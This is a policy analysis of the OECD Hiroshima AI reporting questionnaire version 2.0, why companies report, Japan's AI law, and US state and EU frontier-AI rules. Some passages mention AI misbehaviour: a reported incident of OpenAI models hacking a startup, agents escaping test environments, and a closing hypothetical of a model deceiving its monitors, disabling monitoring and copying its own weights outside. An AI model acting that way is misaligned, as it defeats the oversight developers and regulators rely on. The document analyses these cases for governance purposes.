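Each organisation now marks itself as a model developer, an application developer (which builds products on top of models), a deployer (which uses them), or some combination. The OECD recommends 30 of the 31 questions to model developers and 22 to deployers. Deployers can treat the other nine as less relevant, including those on training data, secure testing and copyright.

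Small firms benefit more from the answers they can choose. In four follow-up questions on cybersecurity, they can tick a box saying that a contract leaves these responsibilities to the company that supplies the model or the servers. This is often the accurate answer for a firm with five employees that rents a model from a frontier developer. A customer who reads the small firm's report may then have to read the supplier's report to learn how the model is protected.

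The OECD also invites organisations to estimate the staff time and money they spend on compliance. This is optional, but if enough of them answer, their estimates would help settle whether voluntary reporting takes as little time and money as its supporters hope.

### Tick-boxes joined to free text

In many questions, organisations now tick boxes and then explain in their own words. The second question, for instance, lists 17 practices for finding vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, including internal and independent external red-teaming, public benchmarks and automated monitoring. Organisations also state whether a national AI safety institute takes part. In a follow-up, they describe who can approve a model's release, what evidence that decision requires and which safeguards must be in place first.

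The checkboxes in version 2.0 set a minimum level of disclosure. Anthropic could answer most of the first questionnaire by linking to other documents, so its report alone did not show whether it used outside red-teamers. Under version 2.0, a company that prefers links must still tick each box or leave it blank. A former employee could also show that a tick is false, for instance if the company never hired the outside red-teamers it claimed.

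Readers can learn little from a tick, though. A company that hired outside testers once can tick the same box as one that hires them before every release. An empty box may mean that the company lacks the practice, considers it irrelevant or prefers not to mention it. In the two long questions on secure testing and cybersecurity, companies can also skip the boxes and describe their approach under "other".

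The new format could even lead to less detail about testing. In 2025 companies had to describe how they test whether a system is fit to leave the development stage, and OpenAI gave the number of outside testers for GPT-4o in its answer. The new format splits that subject among the list of 17 practices, the follow-up on release decisions and a table of the tools an organisation uses at each stage of a system's life. OpenAI could still describe its testers, but there is no longer an obvious place to do so.

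Some of the boxes on copyright are odd because a company that ticks them is stating its legal position rather than reporting a safeguard. One describes data preparation as "transformative", and another describes training as a "non-consumptive use" of the underlying data. Both resemble arguments that developers make to defend training on copyrighted works without permission.

### The questions on agents

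The first questionnaire did not mention agents. Version 2.0 includes them in questions on risk, monitoring, security and what users are told. The most direct one starts with whether an organisation develops or deploys agents at all. If it does, it then indicates which controls it applies:

- limits on what an agent may do, such as which tools it can use
- human approval for sensitive actions, or a way to interrupt the agent
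- monitoring for unusual behaviour
- logs of the agent's actions.

An organisation can also tick "Not currently implemented", an answer that few companies would volunteer in free text. Organisations indicate whether they assess risks from several agents interacting, and whether they can stop a sequence of actions or withdraw an agent's authority after release. Another box covers whether they tell users when a system acts on their behalf, for example by buying something or sending a message.

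These are sensible questions for frontier developers, whose models power many other companies' agents. But in the main question, the OECD defines agents loosely, as systems that can "autonomously plan/act or use tools", which might include a chatbot that searches the web. In a note to that question, it describes agentic AI more narrowly, as several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over extended periods. Two companies with very similar products could therefore answer differently.

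### Which criticisms the revision met

Version 2.0 deals best with the problem of yes-or-no questions. Fourteen of the 31 numbered questions still begin "Does your organization", but all 14 now have a follow-up for details. In 2025 organisations could simply answer "yes" when asked whether they used incident reports. Now they have to explain how they use them to spot new problems, update their risk assessments and trigger corrective action.

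The OECD also made some progress on vague terms. It still does not define an unreasonable risk, but it asks organisations how they set the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable, and points them to the Seoul commitments and other frameworks for examples. Organisations without formal thresholds can instead describe how they make decisions. This should help companies such as ABEJA that struggled with the term. However, the form does not define an "advanced AI system" or an incident.

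The first question now lists specific dangerous capabilities, with one box covering capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. A company can truthfully tick that box even if it has a threshold only for cyberattacks. Companies may also describe situations in which their own models could pose an unreasonable or intolerable risk. This partly addresses the objection from Saeri and colleagues that no question covers the risks a company is exposed to, but the description is optional.

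The revised form only partly addresses the lack of test results that the Brookings study had criticised. Most questions now have a field for the names of the metrics an organisation uses, but not for their values. Companies can also tick a box to indicate that their public documents summarise red-teaming results and add a link, so readers still have to look for the results elsewhere. IT Brief Australia reported that Microsoft considers consistent measurement a major gap in the industry, but the form, which Microsoft helped to develop, does little to close that gap.

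Plans and existing practices are easier to tell apart in a few places. Organisations can answer "Not currently implemented", and they can specify whether their ways of telling users about AI are planned or still in testing. Most free-text questions don't ask for this distinction, so a company can still write that it "may" use outside evaluators without saying whether it ever has.

Some repetition also remains. Two questions, 20 apart, both cover the international standards an organisation uses and have boxes for the same American risk framework and the same family of ISO standards.

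The biggest omission is verification. As of June 2026, the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* page still ruled out any assessment of substance, even though the OECD may ask an organisation for supporting information that it will not publish, and this information would be a natural starting point for an assessment. Version 2.0 also lacks a field for showing which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, which Brookings had recommended. Adding the field would have required very little of the OECD, since the auditor and the company would do the work.

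Tick-boxes make this omission more serious in one respect, because the OECD counts the ticks and reports companies' unverified claims as percentages, which look more like measurements than written answers do.

### The OECD's early findings

The OECD has begun to publish such counts, based on 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026. A fuller analysis will follow, drawing on reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

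The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) gives the most detailed figures so far. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. The scale ranges from a handful of internal research agents at one organisation to agent features in thousands of product releases at another. Uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

| Reported practice | Organisations | Share of the 26 with agents |
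|---|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| A description of how lifecycle risk management covers agents | 16 | 62% |
| Risk assessment of the whole system, not just the model | 8 | 31% |

Assessing the whole system means looking at the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, the other systems it connects to and the work it supports. This matters because the same model can be fairly harmless in a chat window and dangerous with access to a company's payment system. One firm with fewer than ten employees checks each AI tool for "what it could do without human action". Such a check takes no frontier expertise, so it is disappointing that only eight organisations described anything similar.

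The figure of eight may be an undercount, however. Version 2.0 has a box for specific practices on agent risks, which probably explains much of the higher figure of 20. It has no box for assessing the whole system, so organisations had to mention this unprompted, and some of the other 18 may do it without having said so. Some of the 20 may also have ticked the box for a minimal practice.

The OECD can at least produce these figures, which would have been much harder with the first questionnaire. Readers can learn from them how a varied group of organisations approaches agents, and a small firm could use them to see what it has overlooked.

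The totals are much less useful for learning about American frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google make up about an eighth of the 31, and each counts for as much as a Korean preparatory school or the Paris transport operator RATP. All four are surely among the 26 organisations with agents, but the six that reported no specific practices could include all of them or none, and so could the eight that assess whole systems. Neither total therefore shows how many of the frontier developers are in that group.

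All four very likely have specific practices for agents. OpenAI's 2025 report already mentioned monitoring that tracks agents in real time and enforces safe behaviour. But the evidence for this comes from the companies' own writing, and the totals don't add to it.

Mixing the groups also combines different kinds of risk management. A deployer mostly decides which tools and data an agent may use. A frontier developer decides how to train the model, tests its capabilities and may have to contain it before anyone outside the company has access. Good logging by many deployers is not evidence that a developer can contain an unreleased model.

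The OECD could largely solve this by publishing separate figures for model developers, since organisations now declare their roles. The group would still include some small firms that train modest models. The OECD could separate these firms too if organisations answer the optional question about their size.

### The four American companies

The most useful comparison would be between each company's 2025 and 2026 answers. Without the 2026 answers, only the 2025 answers and the changes to the questions are known. Three subjects are good candidates for comparison because the first questionnaire also covered them.

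| Subject | Question in 2025 | Answers in 2025 | Question in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | How the company defines or classifies risks, such as unreasonable ones | OpenAI sorted risks into acceptable, needing mitigation and unacceptable; Anthropic answered by reference | How the company sets the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable |
| Incident reports | Whether the company uses them to identify risks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all answered "yes" | How the company uses them to find problems and trigger corrective action |
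| Secure testing | When and how the company tests in secure environments | OpenAI listed three situations; Anthropic answered by reference | Which of 15 measures the company uses, and who is responsible |

Anthropic had the most room to improve, because its 2025 report contained so little text that ticked boxes alone would give readers more information. For example, the question on secure testing has boxes for isolating test systems from outside networks and for restricting their internet access. In 2025 Anthropic directed readers to the "Security During External Testing" section of its Transparency Hub.

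The hub's summary of voluntary commitments, which Anthropic last updated on 23 July 2026, now covers a Frontier Compliance Framework that the 2025 report did not mention. The 2025 report's links therefore lead to a newer account of Anthropic's policies, which makes it harder to tell what changed between the two reports.

OpenAI and Microsoft, which wrote much longer answers in 2025, might have kept their descriptions and ticked the new format's boxes as well, or replaced some paragraphs with ticks. Microsoft also volunteered in 2025 that none of its incident-level events the previous year had resulted from AI malfunctions. No question in version 2.0 covers that claim, so readers would need to check whether Microsoft repeated it.

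Some of the material in the new reports may again come from work the companies had done for other reasons. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, describes how the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's rules. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU regime covers. Of these, 58% align strongly or partly, which is a little under half of all the questions. Companies that have gathered evidence for the EU can reuse much of it, and the Hiroshima report has the advantage of being public. But the overlap makes it harder to tell whether the questionnaire prompted any new practice that appears in a report.

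### OpenAI's incident and its October report

A good company report addresses the most serious thing that went wrong during the period. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked a startup. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* links to a 22 July *Guardian* story about the incident. The OECD published OpenAI's new report on 2 October, a little over ten weeks after that story.

OpenAI may have finished its report before the disclosure. On the OECD register, 16 of the 31 reports published that day are labelled "Q2 2026" and 15 are labelled "Q3 2026". Organisations submitted them between June and September, so the label probably gives the quarter of submission. OpenAI's report is labelled Q3, so the company could have submitted it in early July, before the news came out. It could also have submitted it in August or September, in which case it would have chosen to leave the incident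 out.

Anthropic's report and the one that is probably Google's are labelled Q2, so both companies most likely submitted in June, before OpenAI disclosed the incident in July. In that case, their silence about it would mean nothing. Microsoft could have mentioned the incident in its Q3 report, because the question on incident reports also covers those from other organisations.

Without OpenAI's answers, the result of the test is unknown, but the questionnaire shows that OpenAI did not have to pass it. Version 2.0 covers how a company receives incident reports, whom it shares them with, how it monitors systems after release and whether it keeps records. None of the questions is about which incidents took place. OpenAI could truthfully tick the box for root-cause analysis, describe its incident log and submit a complete report without mentioning the hack.

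In the first questionnaire, the OECD asked slightly more directly whether a company publicly reports information about incidents. That is now one box in a list of ways to share information, with a follow-up question about the type of information shared. The wording is weaker even though the subject has become more pressing. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* notes that agents have recently escaped their testing environments and that this has intensified discussion of AI's risks.

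News of the incident came out in July, so even a frank answer from OpenAI would not have been the first public account. A yearly report could still describe what the company changed afterwards, such as tighter limits on internet access during tests or a new person with the authority to stop them, and Version 2.0 has suitable questions for this. An answer that named the incident and the changes would be far more informative than a general description of OpenAI's procedures.

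The OECD may also ask an organisation for such an account between annual reports, as a complementary submission. As of 30 November, the OECD register had only one 2026 report from OpenAI. Version 2.0 links to the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics, but the changes the OECD announced at the launch did not include the link to its incident monitor that Plonk had described in January. That link would let readers run this kind of test themselves.

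## Why American companies report, and what Japan can do if they stop

American companies probably report to the OECD because it takes little effort and may help them with customers and officials. There is much less evidence that they do it out of commitment to the Code. If one of them stopped, the Japanese government could ask it to resume and might be able to criticise it by name, but Japan's AI law has no penalty for refusing.

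### The Tokyo interviews

The best evidence on motives comes from interviews that Ema and colleagues held in April and May 2025 with people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Seven were Japanese and four were American: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The researchers also approached the other eight, including Anthropic, but could not interview them in time for the paper, in some cases because nobody replied. Anthropic had taken part by 18 July, when Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) thanked it in *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* for its cooperation.

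Each interview lasted about 30 to 45 minutes, usually with one or two of the people who had drafted the company's report. Interviewees spoke anonymously and not on behalf of their employers. In a few cases the researchers spoke only to someone at a company's Japanese branch. These must have been American companies, since no other foreign ones took part. An employee in Tokyo may not know exactly why headquarters decided to report.

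The interviewees gave different reasons depending on whom they wanted to reach:

- **International bodies:** to show that the company follows emerging global norms, gain recognition and perhaps reduce overlapping reporting duties
- **National officials:** to show that the company is ready for regulation, and to influence it
- **Business customers and partners:** to provide information for purchasing decisions and supplier checks
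- **The public, including shareholders and job-seeking students:** to build trust and a good reputation
- **The company's own staff:** to get departments to agree on how the company governs AI.

Most of these reasons concern what the company gains. The reason closest to commitment to the Code is the wish to follow global norms, and it came with a hope for recognition. The paper does not specify how many companies gave each reason or which reasons the American companies gave.

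The interviewers also had ties to the scheme. Ema's July slides list her as a member of both the University of Tokyo and Japan's AI Safety Institute, and government officials attended the June meeting where companies discussed the findings. An employee whose company had reported mainly for publicity might not have wanted to say so.

The Tokyo researchers also heard only from organisations that had chosen to report. Meta may value its reputation and its influence on regulators as much as Google does, so these motives cannot explain why Google reported and Meta did not. Bogen and colleagues sought out organisations that had not reported. They heard that deciding what to include takes time, and that some specialised firms thought the framework was meant for developers of foundation models. Neither reason is convincing for Meta, which develops such models and helped design the questionnaire.

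### The objection to rankings

Companies told the Tokyo researchers they worried that others would use the reports to score or rank them. Ema and colleagues wrote that the companies preferred to keep the scheme "voluntary and non-evaluative". Many argued that a ranking would be unfair unless it accounted for different business models. This is reasonable, since a telephone company that adapts someone else's model should not need the same tests as OpenAI.

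The researchers largely agreed, citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. A company could raise its score by writing what the scorers wanted to read. But they still wanted false reports to be challenged. In their July slides, they proposed that safety institutes help companies write accurate reports, that public authorities and courts act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and that journalists and civil society look for false claims.

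The objection is also evidence about why companies report. A company that reported to show it was safer than its rivals would presumably welcome a fair comparison. If most companies would rather avoid one, much of the benefit probably comes from simply being on the list. But the researchers did not identify the objectors, so the American companies may have been less worried than the others.

### Internal benefits and changed practices

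Many interviewees valued the work of preparing a report because it made departments compare what they were doing. Speakers at the November 2025 event in Tokyo gave similar accounts. According to Tokyo College, Haruki Kojima of Microsoft Japan said preparing the report had helped the company build a shared internal understanding and take stock of its existing work. Akitsugu Ito of Rakuten said it had shown that many existing IT controls could also be used for AI, and that the company had then considered how to extend them.

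None of the eight companies that spoke named a test, safeguard or rule that it had introduced because of the exercise. Rakuten and ABEJA came fairly close, and ABEJA's representative had noticed gaps in its governance. Momoko Hosono said Fujitsu was feeding the results back into its departments' operations, but the published account gives no example. Each speaker had only about a minute, so they may have left some changes out. Still, Microsoft was the only American company among them, and Kojima described a better understanding of its existing practices, not a change to them.

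### Commitment, benefit or low cost

Three explanations for American participation are plausible, and a company could have all three in mind. Different evidence would support each one.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the Code | Companies adopt practices because of the Code or accept outside checks on their reports |
| Benefit with customers or officials | Buyers or regulators ask for the reports, and companies that depend on them report more often |
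| Low cost | Companies mostly reuse existing text and drop out when the questions require new work |

Commitment has the least direct support. Microsoft has done the most for the scheme, helping to revise the questionnaire and co-hosting the New Delhi session, but a company that only wanted to influence the questions would have done the same. The lack of any named change in practice doesn't disprove commitment, because the Code repeated much of what these companies had promised the White House in 2023. A company that took the Code seriously might have had little left to change.

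Salesforce also appears to expect a commercial benefit from reporting. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Goldman writes that customers expect Salesforce to build ethics into its products from the start, and she wants a company's safety commitments in San Francisco to "carry weight in Tokyo and Brussels". She does not, however, mention any sale that a report helped to win.

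The participation record fits this explanation only loosely. All the large American companies that reported sell AI services to other businesses, while Meta and Apple, which did not report, depend more on consumers and advertisers. But IBM and Nvidia also sell mainly to businesses and have not reported. There is also no public evidence that a report increased an American company's sales in Japan.

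The ease of reporting clearly matters. Some interviewees said they had mostly rearranged information that was already public, and Anthropic's 2025 report consisted largely of links. But a company still needs some reason to spend a few hours on a form. Meta and SpaceXAI did not file reports, even though they have also published safety frameworks and could have produced a report like Anthropic's with little effort.

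American companies therefore most likely report because it takes little effort and they expect it to help them modestly with customers and officials. If so, they have little reason to leave while the questions stay easy, and their participation does not depend much on the White House, but they might leave if reporting became much harder. The OECD could learn more by asking for something companies have not already written, such as the results of a particular test, and seeing which companies stay.

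### What Japan's AI law allows

Japan passed its first general AI law in May 2025. The English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), has 28 main articles and no penalties. Four articles are relevant to what the government could ask of an American developer.

Under Article 7, anyone who develops or provides AI products or services "must cooperate" with the measures the government takes under the law. Universities and research institutes only have to endeavour to cooperate. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to gather information on AI, analyse cases in which misuse has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice or "take other necessary measures". Under Article 25, the government's AI headquarters, chaired by the prime minister,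 may ask private parties for cooperation when it finds this particularly necessary.

None of the law's articles mentions the OECD questionnaire. In practice, the law mostly gives the government grounds to ask questions. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, reads it as authorising ministries to request information from companies. Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* adds that the government may publish the name of a company that violates its obligations. The law does not expressly mention naming companies, so this power presumably comes from the broad wording of Article 16.

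The government would find it hard to use even this power against a company merely for not reporting to the OECD. It would first have to make reporting one of the measures that companies must cooperate with, and so far it has only encouraged reporting. Asking the company directly for the missing information would be more practical. Japanese officials might then learn more than they would from a report, but foreign customers and researchers would learn nothing unless someone published the answer.

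### The link between the law and the Code

Japan's Cabinet Office, in *ＡＩ法に基づく適正性確保に関する指針の整備について*, proposed that the law's guidelines draw on the Hiroshima process's documents and the OECD's AI principles. Japan's Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters adopted the resulting *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* on 19 December 2025.

In it, the headquarters says companies should use international norms, and gives the Code as an example in a footnote. According to another footnote, the document also covers overseas companies. In a third, the headquarters suggests using the reporting framework and an international standard for managing AI to control risks and fulfil social responsibilities. It expects that disclosing such efforts will increase companies' "corporate value" and give them a competitive advantage.

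Japan has therefore made the Code part of its domestic policy, and that policy covers American companies. But the guideline is meant to encourage voluntary efforts, and its footnote on the reporting framework is only a suggestion. An American developer could follow the rest of the guideline without filing a report.

In August 2026, the government also issued principles urging AI companies to disclose the data they train on, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). These principles too cover overseas companies that provide AI in Japan. If Japan can make such requests directly, its officials have less need of the OECD reports for information, though the reports remain useful to other countries.

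Some politicians want the government to have stronger powers. The governing Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) urges the Cabinet Office to examine penalties for companies that ignore Article 16 requests in bad faith. The party worries that in an emergency Japan would have less information than the United States, Europe or China, whose governments have broader powers. It also wants the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important to society should have to report on their safety arrangements. Such a requirement could become a domestic alternative to the OECD questionnaire, but in May 2026 it was still a party proposal.

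The same paper contains some evidence that informal pressure on foreign companies can work. After a foreign company's video generator produced material resembling famous Japanese content, requests from the government or the party led to some improvement. Rights holders had a specific complaint, though, and the company could see what to fix. A missing OECD report would probably cause much less public anger.

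Japan also needs the cooperation of the companies it might want to pressure. In June 2026 the government drafted a revision of its national AI plan that calls for working more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers on risks such as misuse. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the drafters had advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. A government that wants Anthropic's help against cyberattacks is unlikely to criticize the company publicly if it stops reporting.

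### Public contracts and other incentives

Public contracts could give Japan more influence, but the link between them and the Hiroshima reports is weak. In May 2025 Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline on how ministries should buy and use generative AI. According to Yoshinaga, the agency wants ministries to apply the common principles of the government's AI Guidelines for Business throughout procurement and contracting. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes those business guidelines as soft law "without any legally binding force".

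The Code appears in an annex to the business guidelines, in the part for AI developers, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and its economy ministry, METI. A ministry that follows the procurement guideline may therefore apply principles similar to the Code's when it chooses a supplier. But Yoshinaga does not describe an OECD report as a condition of winning a contract, or even as an advantage in bidding for one.

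Bogen and colleagues propose that Friends Group governments and large corporate buyers consider how a meaningful report could count in a company's favour in procurement, partnership or funding decisions. This seems easier to adopt than the compulsory condition da Mota and colleagues favour, since a ministry could award a few points for a detailed report without excluding any supplier. But the ministry would have to judge what counts as detailed, and companies would face the kind of scoring they objected to in Tokyo.

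For now, Japan mostly offers help and recognition. The communications ministry has written a Japanese-language guide to joining the scheme, *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*, with translations of the questions, explanations of their purpose and examples of good practice. The guide does little for an American company that already has staff to write such reports in English. Ema and colleagues have suggested a logo for participants, briefings for institutional investors and an annual summit in Hiroshima. The briefings might matter most, since one interviewee thought investors' interest could strongly motivate companies.

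Yoshinaga argues that companies in Japan tend to follow guidelines even without penalties, because they fear damage to their reputation, the loss of government support or stricter rules later. She writes that foreign companies could also face operational restrictions or closer oversight, though she gives no example. Japanese companies were about as likely as American organisations to report again in 2026, which suggests that this pressure does not extend to the OECD questionnaire.

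### Late reports and the case for leniency

No government is known to have reacted publicly when a company reported late or missed a round. Iida spoke in Tokyo four weeks after the OECD published Amazon's overdue first report. In the published account of his remarks, he welcomed the new Japanese participants and did not mention Amazon. Officials may have contacted companies privately, but other companies would not learn from a private reminder that missing a round has consequences. The OECD accepts reports at any time, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has missed a round.

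Supporters of the scheme can reply that this leniency keeps companies participating. They can argue that a stricter scheme would lose some of the American developers, and that a modest report from OpenAI is more useful than a demanding form that it ignores. The objections to ranking in Tokyo support this view, and so does the reporting record, since four of the five large American developers have probably reported twice.

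Despite the leniency, Meta and SpaceXAI did not take part, and Amazon had not submitted a second report by the end of November 2026. Fear of outside judgement does not seem to explain why Meta and IBM stayed out, since both cooperated with Stanford's transparency assessment.

Version 2.0 was a small test of whether stricter questions drive companies away, and most of the large American developers still reported. But the new form has no scores, audits or compulsory test results, so the companies have not yet had to decide whether to stay in a demanding scheme. The OECD could start with an optional field for independent audits, since a company that disliked it could leave it blank and keep reporting.

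## What American and European law already requires

State law now requires the largest American developers to publish more about severe risks than the Hiroshima questionnaire asks for, and they face fines if they don't. EU rules add duties, though much of the information they require goes to a regulator. For these companies, the OECD report is mainly useful on subjects the laws don't cover. The framework also includes many organisations that the laws don't apply to.

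### The state laws

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside assessors were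 involved.

These duties resemble Actions 3 and 5 of the Code, but California requires at least a summary of the assessment results, and the Hiroshima questionnaire does not.

California law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A company can therefore comply without publishing anything about bias or privacy.

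New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. New York's law differs mainly in that it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations, and requires a statement, renewed every two years, that names the developer's owners and contacts. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may add further reporting or publication requirements.

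Illinois went further on verification. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

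The OECD scheme has nothing comparable to the Illinois audit, but a company with an undemanding framework could pass that audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which largely means having a framework that covers the listed subjects and following it.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws reach effectively any major frontier developer in the world, because its models will be available to users in those states. Meta and SpaceXAI have never reported to the OECD, but they very likely have to publish under SB 53. The states have therefore closed the biggest gap in the Hiroshima framework's American coverage, at least for catastrophic risks.

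It is less clear how much the laws change what the leading companies do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that states passed the more modest bills, which mirror industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. California's legislators acknowledged that publishing a safety framework was already standard practice among the major developers. But they judged that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient, and concluded that it should be mandatory. For OpenAI or Anthropic, the main effect may be that they can no longer stop publishing their frameworks.

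### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration wants Congress to replace these laws with a single, lighter standard. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The White House followed with legislative recommendations in March 2026. Two earlier attempts in Congress to override state AI policy had failed, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026).

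Two drafts have since combined an override of state laws with new federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

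The second draft comes from Senate negotiators. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

The state laws still stood in early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the Democratic victory in the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though it could lead to a federal standard. The House draft would override the state laws but still legally require developers to disclose. An override without that requirement would make the Hiroshima reports more important, although companies could keep publishing system cards and safety frameworks voluntarily.

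### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, including American ones. It imposes extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, but the Act applies to both.

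According to CSIS, the EU regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any US state law. Its computing thresholds are lower, and regulators can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. The harms it covers include violations of rights, environmental damage and large-scale manipulation, as well as mass casualties.

The public sees only part of what the EU collects. Companies must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Those that follow the code's safety chapter send the regulator a full safety framework and a report on each model, but publish summaries of these only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

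The code also covers who in a company decides what, a subject on which the Hiroshima reports seemed particularly useful. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities a company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must describe this division in its safety framework and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. The regulator should therefore get a fuller answer than OECD readers do, but the public may find the OECD report easier to obtain.

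### The schemes side by side

The table compares the duties of a large American developer under each scheme. The EU column combines the Act with the code of practice, and "framework" means a safety framework.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code | Hiroshima questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models in New York | Same thresholds | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties for systemic risk | Organisations that volunteer |
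| What they publish | Framework; report on each new model with risk results | Same as California | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit | Training-data summary; some summaries of framework and model reports | Answers about the whole organisation |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
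| Outside checking | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | Same as California | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Regulator's supervision; outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Removal from the list |

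The state fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which a developer counts as large. The states therefore differ from the OECD more in having an official who can take a company to court than in the fines themselves. The EU's maximum fine could hurt even a very large company.

California's attorney general may also be able to act on a false Hiroshima report. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk, and the wording is not limited to documents the law requires. If a large developer falsely told the OECD that it tests every model for help with biological weapons, the attorney general could presumably seek a fine, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. New York and Illinois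 have the same prohibition.

### One incident under each scheme

Suppose a large American developer discovers that a model it uses internally has deceived the staff who monitor it, disabled some of the monitoring and copied its own weights to an outside server. The developer deletes the copy, and nobody is hurt.

In California, stolen or copied weights count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, so the copying alone would not qualify. The deception would qualify if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The developer would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report would include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

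The public would not see the report, which is exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals once a year, so a reader might learn that developers had reported two incidents, but not which companies reported them.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way. Once their laws take effect, the developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. Reports would go to the new office in New York, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. These reports are also confidential. New York will start publishing anonymised totals in 2028, and Illinois in 2029.

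Under the EU code of practice, the copied weights would matter more than the deception. The code treats a model copying its own weights to the outside as a cybersecurity breach, and companies have five days to report a serious breach to the regulator.

The OECD would not require any account of the incident, because its questions cover only the developer's procedures.

A regulator would therefore learn of the incident under all three state laws and the EU code, but none of the five schemes guarantees that the public would hear about it soon. The public might learn some details later. If the developer released the model, state law would require it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, and an honest summary would probably mention the behaviour.

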